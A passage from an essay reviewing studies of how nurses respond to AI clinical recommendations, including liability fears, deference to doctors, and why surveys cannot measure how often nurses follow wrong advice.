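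The study sorted nurses into groups labelled over-trusting (26.8%), balanced (41.0%) and resistant (32.2%). The researchers formed these groups from answers about workload, distress, sleep, resilience and team climate, and compared them with attitudes to AI only afterwards, so the 26.8% is not the share of nurses who would follow wrong advice.

The resistant nurses also felt least able to raise concerns in their teams. A nurse can dismiss an alert without telling anybody, which may be easier than arguing about it in a team where she doesn't feel safe. Hart refused the treatment and also told the charge nurse why. A hospital that counted only overrides wouldn't know whether nurses had also raised their concerns.

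*Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven online focus groups in Istanbul with 38 intensive care nurses. One situation they discussed was a misleading but persuasive AI recommendation. The nurses said they would check the data, reassess the patient and make the final decision themselves. One said, "We do not directly follow even what doctors say; we question some things."

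These nurses were describing what they expected to do, since 92% had never or rarely used AI for problems in intensive care. They also answered in front of about five colleagues, which would make it embarrassing to admit that they might simply follow the AI. Sengul and colleagues state that the discussions don't show how nurses would act in practice.

Several of the Istanbul nurses gave legal responsibility as a reason to question AI, saying they would be blamed if they followed a bad recommendation and a patient was harmed. The Imperial script uses the fear of being blamed both for following wrong advice and for dismissing correct advice, and a Canadian survey suggests that many nurses have these worries. In *Community Health Nurses’ Knowledge and Perceptions of AI in Canada* (2026), 157 of 202 nurses (78%) were concerned about their responsibility if AI gave a wrong recommendation, and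 149 (74%) if they dismissed a correct one, so at least half must have had both concerns.

A nurse in that position may feel exposed whatever she does. In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) interviewed 61 intensive care clinicians and surveyed 19 data scientists. They argue that staff should not carry full responsibility for an AI system they can't understand, predict or control. Limiting responsibility in this way would weaken the legal argument for following the AI, but it could also give nurses less reason to check it.

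Rank also complicates the answers. Most respondents to a Saudi survey, *Assessing Nurses' Knowledge Regarding the Application of Artificial Intelligence Among Nursing Practice*, said they would follow the doctor if the doctor and the AI disagreed. That is reassuring when the AI is wrong and the doctor is right, but it doesn't show what a nurse would do when a senior colleague agrees with the AI, as the charge nurse did in Henderson.

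These surveys can't measure how often nurses defer to wrong advice, partly because people predict their own behaviour badly, as Hofling's telephoned overdose study suggests, and partly because they can't report mistakes they never noticed. A nurse who accepts a plausible but wrong alert has no reason to remember it, and may honestly say that she always checks.

Hospital records would be better evidence. Software logs could show which alerts nurses followed, and independent reviewers could use the patients' charts to judge which of those alerts were wrong. Clej and colleagues did not have software logs. Even with them, there would be little record of a conversation like Hart's unless somebody wrote it down.
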